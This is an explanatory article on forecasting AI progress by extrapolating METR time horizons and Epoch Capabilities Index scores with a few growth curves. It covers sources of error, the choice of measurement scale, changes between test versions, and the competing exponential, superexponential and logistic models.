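# Forecasting AI progress with a few assumed growth curves: assumptions, uncertainty and error

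## What a growth-curve forecast of AI progress consists of

A growth-curve forecast of AI progress predicts when AI systems will reach a certain level of ability by extending a past trend. The forecaster picks a measure of ability and collects data points, usually one score and one release date for each AI system. The forecaster then chooses a growth model, a formula with a few adjustable numbers that gives the measure as a function of time. Finally, the forecaster sets a threshold, a score that stands for some milestone such as "AI can do a month of a programmer's work unaided", and finds the date when the curve crosses it. Every forecast of this kind has these parts, whether it is a pencil line on a chart or a simulation with dozens of inputs.

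The approach is decades old. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil extended the growth trend in computing power to estimate when it would match the operations per second of a human brain. Moravec's forecast for human-level AI was 2010 in his 1988 work and 2040 in his 1999 work. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated how much computing it would take to train the equivalent of a human brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an update from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recounts this history and then uses a newer method, extending the trend in AI systems' results on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

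### Two measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon does not depend on the system's own speed. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's test tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

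Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In May METR added an early version of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

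The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per AI model, so that models can be compared over time (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Its weakness is that a point on the index corresponds to no particular amount of work, so readers can't tell from a score of 160 what a system can do. The record in mid-November 2026 was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) relays a rule of thumb that a gain of about five ECI points has accompanied each doubling of the 80% time horizon. If this still holds, the rise from 169 to 174 corresponds to about one doubling.

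### The simplest case

Suppose that the time horizon grows exponentially, which means that it doubles again and again in the same length of time. The forecast then fits on one line:

date = today + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

The number of doublings needed to reach a threshold is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the present level. For example, if the present horizon is 12 hours and the threshold is 167 hours, which is one working month, the ratio is 13.9 and log₂(13.9) is 3.8. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, it will reach the threshold about 15 months from today. Repeated doubling confirms this, since the horizon would be 96 hours after 12 months and 192 hours after 16, passing 167 shortly before month 16. For an index such as the ECI, if its record rises by a steady number of points a year, the number of years to the threshold is the gap in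 points divided by the points gained per year.

Both inputs are illustrative but plausible. Twelve hours is close to METR's figure for Opus 4.6, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months.

"Today" in the formula has to be the date of the level used as the present one. Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. Counting from then, the horizon reaches a working month in May 2027. A forecaster who treated the same 12 hours as the current level in December 2026 would get March 2028, ten months later, with the same assumptions about the trend. This mistake is easy to make because published lists lag. METR cautions readers not to treat its own list as a complete record of the most capable models.

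### Why forecasters use only a few curves

A curve with enough adjustable numbers can pass through any set of points, and there are few points here. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's horizons from data on 228 tasks but only 26 AI systems. Each system is one point on a chart of horizon against release date, so the chart has only 26 points.

An exponential has two parameters, a starting level and a doubling time, and a couple of dozen data points can be enough to estimate both fairly well. An S-shaped curve has a third, the ceiling at which growth stops. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so until growth visibly slows, the data give almost no information about the ceiling. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve, because small differences in the data would produce wildly different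 ceilings. METR faced the same trade-off over how many parameters to fit in its own measurements. To compute a horizon, it estimates how steeply a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and it had been estimating that slope separately for each system. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR reported that one common slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes did.

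The other reason is that people can check a simple curve. Anyone who disagrees with the 15-month forecast above can replace the number they reject and see how the date changes. This gets harder as forecasting models gain inputs. The AI Futures Project's model has many more, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that only some of the values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The project put the model on a website where readers can change the guesses, which helps, but they need an opinion on far more than two numbers to use it.

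### Five sources of error

The 15-month estimate can be wrong because of the measurement, the fitted numbers, the form of the curve, the link between the threshold and the milestone, or events outside the model. It is useful to separate these sources of error because a forecast can be very precise about one of them and provide almost no information about the others.

The measurement of the present level, 12 hours, may be wrong. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in both directions, mostly because the result depends so much on which tasks are in the set. A true level of 6 hours would lengthen the forecast from 15 months to 19, and a true level of 24 hours would shorten it to 11. The figure for Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR leaves out the publicly available tasks, and using that figure as the starting point adds three months. ECI scores also vary. Lee, in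 *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166, while Bogaart and colleagues give it 169. Epoch recently changed its statistical method, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, but this moved the stronger models' scores by only about a point on average, so it probably does not account for the whole gap. By the five-point rule of thumb, a three-point gap is more than half a doubling.

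These errors are large, but their effect on the forecast date is limited because the date depends on the logarithm of the level. If the level is wrong by a factor of two, the date shifts by one doubling time, however far away the threshold is.

**The fitted numbers.** The formula multiplies an error in the doubling time, unlike an error in the level, by the number of doublings still to come. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis with uncertain human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way if the human times contain a systematic error as big as the usual spread between people. In the example, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the forecast date by a month and a half, and a factor of 2.3 in the level moves it by nearly five months.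 The error in the level therefore matters more for a threshold this close.

That comparison holds the data period fixed, but the choice of period affects the forecast much more. METR's original paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. With a doubling time of seven months instead of four, the horizon would reach a working month in 27 months.

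Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the values of a growth model's parameters, assuming the model is right. An ordinary confidence interval expresses it, and more data reduces it.

**The form of the curve.** *METR Time Horizons* has the horizon growing about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. Exponential growth would have given roughly the same rate in both periods, so the difference looks more like a sign that a single exponential is the wrong description than a dispute about which doubling time to use. The post forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. Someone who believes that should not extend the recent trend very far, however well it fits the data.

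Structural uncertainty is doubt about which growth model is right, or whether any of the models under consideration is. A confidence interval around a doubling time does not include this doubt, because calculating the interval assumes exponential growth. Choosing an exponential is a structural assumption, and so is choosing a short list of curves to compare.

Changes in doubling time matter more when the threshold is further away. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the forecast reaches the working-month threshold in 13 months; if each takes 10% more, it does so in 17. That four-month difference is tolerable. For a threshold of a working year (2,000 hours), the plain exponential gives 30 months, and the two variants give 22 and 41. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point about current forecasts, that small changes in acceleration produce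 dramatic differences in dates.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives reasons to expect the trend to bend in either direction. Limits on chips, investment and energy would slow it, while AI systems that speed up AI research would quicken it. Some evidence for the second effect comes from one company, Anthropic, over one year. METR's investigators estimated that scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

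**The link between threshold and milestone.** A 167-hour time horizon matters only as a stand-in for a milestone, perhaps the point at which an AI company no longer needs human programmers. The choice of 167 hours is a judgement, and the AI Futures Project calls its own equivalent a guess. If a forecaster uses a working year instead, the same data and the same curve give a wait twice as long.

The judgement is hard because benchmark tasks are tidier than jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and the human times come from people new to the problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed on the company's own research tasks. In October the rate was 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight. The 50% horizon on that work would be a few hours at most, while a model from February already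 had a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks. After making his own adjustments, Naam estimates that the gap at 80% success is 33-fold for OpenAI. If a gap of that size stayed constant, it would add five doublings, or 20 months, to the example. He argues that it is growing, in which case the real-world measure needs its own curve rather than a delayed copy of the benchmark trend. Part of the gap surely comes from whose hours are counted, since an insider does a familiar task faster than a newcomer. The need for judgement in real work explains another part. Newsroom America reports that when METR had AI models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

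Disagreement about the milestone can matter more than all of this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, cites a survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

A growth curve assumes that the conditions behind its past data will continue. It has no term for a war, an export ban or an agreement to stop AI development. A model that includes chip supply can represent a chip shortage, but the one-line formula cannot. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project adjusted for such omissions by hand, moving his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and for shortages of training data that it leaves out.

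A deliberate slowdown is a current example. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for one across the leading laboratories, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. A twelve-month halt starting now would turn the 15 months into 27, about the same change as lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven. METR's measurements contain no information about how likely such a halt is.

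## Choosing the measure and its scale

The apparent shape of AI progress depends largely on the units of the vertical axis. The record ECI score has risen roughly linearly, but the same kind of progress looks exponential when measured in time horizons, because the ECI behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon. By the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a rise of 15 points a year means three doublings a year. A one-hour horizon would then grow to 8 hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three.

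The two measures are similar because both, as Nguyen and Fithian describe them, apply item-response theory, which places test-takers and questions on one scale and models the chance of success from the gap between ability and difficulty. Epoch estimates abilities and difficulties from benchmark scores alone. METR uses the logarithm of the time humans take on a task as its difficulty, so the logarithm of a model's time horizon serves as its ability.

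Changing the scale changes the forecast date if the forecaster fits the same formula again on the new scale, but not if they convert the fitted curve along with the data. Suppose the horizon was 3 hours a year ago and is 12 hours now. A straight line through the hours adds 9 hours a year and reaches a working month (167 hours) in 17 years. A straight line through the logarithms multiplies the horizon by four each year and reaches a working month in just under two years. The full record, which runs from seconds to hours, rules out the first line, but it helps much less in choosing between a straight line and a slightly curved one on the logarithmic scale. A curve that is simple on one scale may also be complicated on another, so the choice of scale is a structural assumption.

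### Whether any scale is the right one

An ideal scale would measure capability itself, and each unit would represent the same amount of improvement, just as each degree on a thermometer represents the same rise in temperature. There is a good argument that AI has no such scale. Exam marks have the same problem. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test did better than someone who got 4, but isn't necessarily 50% better at maths.

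Unlike raw benchmark scores, the ECI adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark, but its units still depend on the S-shaped curve Epoch chose to convert scores into distances on the index. A slightly different curve could fit the scores about as well, but would stretch some parts of the index and squeeze others. The index also relies on the assumed curve to separate a real gain in ability from a change in how finely new benchmarks distinguish strong systems.

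Time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit, but hours are not units of capability either. A plumber may need ten minutes to fix a leak that takes a novice all afternoon, but few people would call the plumber twenty times as able. In January 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, on an older set of tasks, and later estimated its successor Opus 4.6's at almost 12 hours. Treating capability as proportional to hours would lead to the strange conclusion that this one upgrade added more capability than all earlier AI progress.

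A scale can be useful without measuring capability itself if its units mean something outside the test. Human working time meets this condition because employers pay for work by the hour and most people can picture a task that takes a day. It also lets forecasters compare results from tests that have nothing else in common. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of AI systems in 2035, because nobody has built benchmarks hard enough to challenge them. A forecaster can still set a threshold today, such as tasks that take a person a working month.

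This answers the objection for forecasts whose threshold is a task length. The objection still applies to the claim that AI is improving faster than before, because that claim depends on equal steps on the scale representing equal improvements.

The reply also requires human time to predict which tasks AI systems can do. It does so well on METR's software tasks, and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests this is because AI agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. The link is weaker elsewhere. METR found little correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and its January note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. In a test built from freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often AI succeeded at it. A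 12-hour horizon therefore describes performance on tasks like METR's.

### From test results to a time horizon

METR's calculation starts with how long each task takes a human. The 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, and the time they take ranges from about a second to between 20 and 30 hours. METR times skilled professionals on the tasks, typically over about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, so it relied on an expert's estimate.

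Each AI system then attempts each task, usually eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. For each system, METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives each task in a large family less weight so that near-duplicates do not dominate the fit.

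Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. A system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. If the slope is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 1 hour 11 minutes, which is close to METR's figure for Opus 4.6. Both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, so they are not independent measurements. A system's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at very long tasks, because the fitted curve becomes shallower.

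METR calculates error bars by repeating the fit many times on randomly redrawn families, tasks and attempts, and reports the range that contains 95% of the estimates. The calculation does not use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian stress this because it means that METR found exponential growth without assuming it.

### How wrong a single horizon can be

The largest source of error that METR has identified is the choice of tasks, which can change its estimates by a factor of two in either direction. METR's January note gave a 95% range for Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Other choices matter less, but most of those that METR examined in March 2026 lower the recent estimates.

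| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Use another reasonable success curve | Recent systems: down by up to 35% | METR |
| Leave out the public tasks | Opus 4.6: down 40%; most others: within 5–10% | METR |
| Correct for noise in human times | Opus 4.6: down roughly 25–40%, very uncertain | METR |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | Recent systems: down 10–15% | METR |
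| Remove the mistaken penalty on steep curves | Recent systems: down by up to 20% | METR |
| Count failed human attempts | Up 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |

These percentages do not simply add up, since several of the changes correct overlapping problems.

The choice of success curve affects the estimated horizons. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real systems sometimes fail them, and a failure counts heavily against a prediction of 99.9%. These failures make the best-fitting curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR demonstrated this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although this record was strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve, and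 the estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 80%.

METR's software also applied a mistaken penalty through regularization, a standard technique that discourages extreme fitted values. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest systems until METR corrected it in March 2026.

Opus 4.6's horizon dropped 40% without the public tasks. Almost all of the drop came from four machine-learning tasks, on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how far a few tasks can move a horizon. Opus 4.6 could also have seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

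Noise in the human times is harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times came out too high, which inflates the measured horizons of systems that solve them. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a data set with no noise. This is a long extrapolation, and METR says it cannot rule out any reduction in the horizons between zero and 60%.

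Counting the failed human attempts would have the opposite effect. METR ignores them because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but someone giving up after five hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that METR used a small and biased sample of its own peers. METR acknowledges that top engineers would be faster, and their faster times would shorten every horizon.

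An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not change the doubling time. But several of these errors affect the newest systems most. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 12 hours in a year, doubling every 3.3 months. If the 1-hour figure is correct but the 12-hour figure should be 30% lower, the doubling time is 3.9 months.

Such errors matter less over the whole series, because METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, but they matter more in a trend fitted to only one or two recent years. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler adds that if stronger people worked on the harder tasks, the measured doubling time could be wrong even over the full period. The public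 data are not enough to determine whether this happened.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from which AI systems solved it, then fitting a flexible curve between difficulty and human time. The curve is close to a straight line on a logarithmic time scale except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. For AI systems, a half-hour task is on average only slightly harder than a two-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

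They checked this by hiding a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the results on them. Their curves were more accurate than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual systems, the difference was too small to be sure of.

A growth rate can be badly distorted by a range in which the time horizon doubles with less gain in ability than usual. Suppose that AI ability rises at a constant pace that normally doubles the horizon every six months, but that doublings between 2 and 32 minutes take only a quarter of that time. The horizon doubles four times in six months to cross that range, then takes a year to double twice more, to about two hours. A forecaster who fits an exponential to these 18 months finds a doubling time of three months, when the correct figure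 for the next stretch is six months.

When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability scores from their model, the scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, more closely than their own recalculated horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. To predict when the horizon will reach a working month, a forecaster still has to convert ability back into hours, which requires knowing how difficulty changes beyond 30 hours. The suite behind these estimates had no tasks longer than that. If difficulty levels off again in that range, the horizon will reach a working month sooner than the straight line predicts, and if difficulty rises more steeply, it will do so later.

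### Joining versions and data sets

As AI systems approach 100% on an ordinary benchmark, their scores flatten whether or not AI progress has slowed, so an S-shaped curve fitted to those scores may describe only the limits of the test. A similar limit widens the error bars on METR's estimates, because its task suite has too few difficult tasks to show where a strong system starts to fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the recently expanded suite as nearly saturated.

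Adding harder tasks helps measure more capable systems, but the new scores may not be on the same scale as the old ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also fixed or removed flawed tasks, switched to different testing software and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 AI systems. The horizons changed somewhat, and the estimated pace of progress became much faster, as *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes.

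*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems that METR measured on both versions, plotting the logarithms of the new horizons against those of the old ones. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which would leave doubling times unchanged. The slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, a twofold difference on the old version becomes 2.3-fold on the new one, and a doubling time of 7 months becomes 5.8 months, even though the AI systems are the same.

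If a forecaster keeps the old values for older systems and adds new values for recent ones, the series will bend upwards at the join. A superexponential curve may then fit it better than an exponential simply because the test changed. A general shift in level between the versions would also add a jump or drop, which could look like a breakthrough or a stall.

Seven systems is a small sample, and Costa's method treats the old horizons as exact. He calculates that a comparison of this kind would reliably detect a slope only if it differed from 1 by at least about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 31 systems. The answer can also depend on the scale. For six systems tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on its harder successor MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 0.98 using log-odds but 1.31 using plain percentages, so the two tests appear to differ by little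 more than a shift on the log-odds scale but not on the percentage scale.

Forecasts based on computing power need systems with both a compute estimate and a capability score. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, 43 had a training compute estimate and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. All 35 open-weight systems, whose developers release the trained model for others to run, had compute estimates but no horizons. Most closed systems lacked compute estimates, including all those from 2026. Costa selected the systems himself, so these figures do not describe the whole industry. Still, a curve relating compute to time horizons would rest on a few older systems and provide little direct evidence about the latest ones.

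### Checks before fitting a trend

A forecaster should first check whether the newest systems lie beyond the range of the tasks. This requires more than comparing a system's horizon with the longest task. For example, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, so its fitted chance of success is still 37% at 30 hours and does not fall to 20% until about 120 hours. METR had no tasks in that range, so that part of the curve depends only on the formula. If a system's horizon is close to the limit or past it, the forecaster should treat the horizon as a lower bound and check how much the trend changes without it.

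Several other checks are possible with published data:

- Count the tasks that are about as long as the newest horizons or longer, and find out how many have measured human times. A suite of 228 tasks may have only a few that matter for the latest system.
- Use one version of the test throughout. METR publishes versions 1.0 and 1.1 as separate series, and its November 2026 update needs the same care. If some older systems have only old scores, estimate the conversion from systems with both and include the uncertainty of that conversion in the forecast.
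- Refit the trend without the most influential system. Where results for individual tasks are available, also remove one task family at a time.
- Repeat the forecast on another scale, such as the ECI, and convert the threshold using systems that have both scores. If the date moves by years, the data have not settled which scale to use.
- For a forecast based on compute, list the systems that have both measurements before fitting anything. It may turn out that there are only seven.
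- Check how much of the evidence comes from the same organisation. In Costa's audit, METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results. Two forecasts that both use its tasks can agree because they share the same measurement errors.

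## Writing down the candidate curves

After assembling a consistent series of measurements, a forecaster chooses a formula to extend it. Formulas are easiest to compare by counting doublings. Every curve that rises from 12 hours to a working month (167 hours) goes through the same 3.8 doublings. The curves differ in how long each doubling takes and in whether the doublings ever stop.

In the table, H₀ is the horizon today and t is the number of months from now. The other letters are numbers the forecaster must estimate or assume.

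| Curve | Horizon after t months | Numbers to fit | Doubling time | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | H₀ × 2^(t/D) | 2 | Constant at D | Inputs that multiply at a steady rate |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | H₀ × 2^(bt + ct²) | 3 | Shrinks but never reaches zero | Inputs whose growth rate keeps rising |
| Fixed shrinkage | H₀ × (1 − t/T)^(−k) | 3 | Each is r times the last; zero at month T | Progress that speeds up further progress |
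| Hyperbola | H₀ ÷ (1 − t/T) | 2 | Each is half the last; zero at month T | A stronger form of the same feedback |
| Logistic | K ÷ (1 + (K/H₀ − 1) × e^(−gt)) | 3 | Lengthens until doubling stops below the ceiling K | An input that runs out |
| Two straight pieces | H₀ × 2^(t/D₁) until month s, then growth with doubling time D₂ | 4 | One constant, then another | A change of method or budget |

The quadratic has the weakest theoretical support. Its growth rate rises by the same amount every month, and there is no particular reason why AI progress should do that. Forecasters use it because almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola over a short stretch. A power law, which replaces the square with some other power of time, is more flexible but adds a fourth number to fit. Over long stretches a parabola can be badly wrong, including when it is extended into the past. If the horizon is 12 hours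 now and the next two doublings take 4 months and 3.6 months, the parabola has its lowest point 32 months ago, at 52 minutes. That would mean no AI system had ever had a horizon shorter than 52 minutes, but METR's series starts at a few seconds.

The names of these curves also cause confusion. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight formulas, but for time horizons it fits them to the logarithm of the horizon. "Linear" here means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially. "Exponential" means that the logarithm itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time halves at regular intervals. "Hyperbolic" means that the logarithm goes to infinity at a finite date, so the horizon in hours is H₀ × 2^(mt/(T − t)). Two forecasters who both report a hyperbolic fit may therefore have used different curves.

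### Fitting endless doublings into a finite time

It may seem odd that a quantity can double infinitely many times before a fixed date. Suppose that the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, with r below 1. The time S for all the doublings together is

S = D + rD + r²D + r³D + …

Multiplying both sides by r gives the same list without its first term:

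rS = rD + r²D + r³D + … = S − D

Rearranging gives S = D ÷ (1 − r). If the forecaster stops after n doublings, the same steps give D × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r).

With D = 4 and r = 0.9, the first four doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 and 2.92 months, or 13.8 months in total. All the doublings together take 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, which is the T in the table. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, relied partly on a curve like this, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If r is 1, the curve is an ordinary exponential with no end date. If r is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the horizon still passes every level eventually.

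The end date depends heavily on r. It is 80 months away for r = 0.95, 40 months for r = 0.9 and 27 months for r = 0.85. The dates for reaching a working month differ much less, at 14.2, 13.2 and 12.3 months. A forecaster would need very precise data on the next few doublings to tell these three values of r apart.

Solving for the horizon gives the formula in the table, with k = ln 2 ÷ ln(1/r). For r = 0.9, k is about 6.6. For r = 0.5, k is 1 and the formula becomes the plain hyperbola, so the hyperbola is the special case of fixed shrinkage in which every doubling takes half as long as the one before.

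Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, derive the same family of curves from a feedback law in which software progress gets faster as software quality rises. Their illustrative numbers imply r = 0.763. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the sum above gives an end date of 19.0 months, which matches their figure. They also calculate the end date if 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by today's growth rate. Because growth speeds up during the first doubling, that doubling takes only 3.9 months, and the end date is earlier, at 16.65 months. Confusing the two kinds of doubling time causes a smaller error when doubling times shrink more slowly. In the 40-month example, it moves the end date by two months.

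### One example on every curve

Each curve in the next table starts at 12 hours and first doubles after 4 months. If a curve has another parameter, the table lists the value chosen for it. The results are in months from today.

| Curve | 167 hours (a working month) | 2,000 hours (a working year) | 250,000 hours (125 working years) | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 15 | 30 | 57 | Never |
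| Quadratic in the logarithm, second doubling in 3.6 months | 13 | 23 | 38 | Never |
| Fixed shrinkage, r = 0.9 | 13 | 22 | 31 | 40 |
| Hyperbola in the logarithm, second doubling in 3.6 months | 13 | 22 | 34 | 76 |
| Plain hyperbola | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 48 hours | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Two pieces, doubling every 7 months from month 8 | 21 | 46 | 94 | Never |

The choice of curve affects the forecast dates of distant thresholds much more than those of near ones. The quadratic and the fixed-shrinkage curve share their first two doublings and reach a working month within a week of each other. By 125 working years they are seven months apart, and only the fixed-shrinkage curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Data on the first two doublings could not distinguish the two curves, because both pass through the same three points. The hyperbola in the logarithm also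 passes through those points, but it reaches infinity three years later than the fixed-shrinkage curve.

The plain hyperbola is far more extreme because it has no separate parameter for how strongly growth accelerates. Once the forecaster has a present level and a first doubling time, the end date is always twice that doubling time away. Anyone who thinks growth is only slightly faster than exponential needs a curve with an adjustable r.

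On the logistic curve, the horizon is 24 hours after 4 months, 36 after 8 and 43 after 12, and it never doubles a second time. This result depends on the ceiling being very close to the present level. If the ceiling is 1,000 hours, the horizon reaches a working month after 16 months, less than a month later than on the exponential, but it never reaches a working year. A forecaster who cares only about the working month can ignore a ceiling that high.

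### The case for exponential growth

Exponential growth requires only that the inputs to AI multiply at a steady rate and that each multiplication of the inputs multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If developers use ten times as much training data every year, and each tenfold increase multiplies the horizon by eight, the horizon grows eightfold a year.

In *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, Sourbut (2026) offers a reason why data might have this effect. He treats a task as a chain of subtasks, and human working time as a rough count of them. Following a model by Toby Ord, he assumes that each AI system has a fixed chance P of failing at any subtask, so its chance of completing n subtasks is (1 − P)ⁿ. A system that fails at 2% of subtasks has an even chance of finishing a task with 34 of them, while one that fails at 1% has an even chance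 of finishing a task with 69.

When the failure rate per subtask, P, is small, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 ÷ P subtasks. A horizon that doubles every four months therefore means a failure rate that halves every four months. Sourbut's best guess, which he says he is unsure about, is that the failure rate falls as a power of the amount of relevant training data, and that developers have increased this data roughly exponentially. A power law would fit the pattern, but it wouldn't explain why more data reduces failures at that particular rate.

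Sourbut compares the time-horizon trend with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under Wright's law, a more general rule, costs fall by a similar proportion each time cumulative production doubles. The two rules give similar forecasts as long as production grows exponentially. If production slows, Wright's law can still work, but a forecast based only on time will be wrong. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who extends the time-horizon trend is assuming that its inputs will keep growing exponentially.

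METR's figures cast doubt on the simple version of this model, which assumes a constant failure rate. Under that assumption, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is little more than one hour. Some of the gap may come from METR's logistic success curve, which tends to lower 80% horizons. The rest probably reflects differences between tasks. Some short tasks include a step the system cannot do, and some long ones consist of many easy steps, so one failure rate does not describe them all. A model with varied failure rates can still produce exponential growth, but only if the whole mixture of rates improves at a steady pace.

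### Whether a horizon can be infinite

The main theoretical argument for superexponential growth, made in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), starts from the claim that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Their time horizon would then be infinite. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so growth would at some point have to become faster than exponential to reach infinity. One of the main authors on METR's original time-horizon study considers this a good argument.

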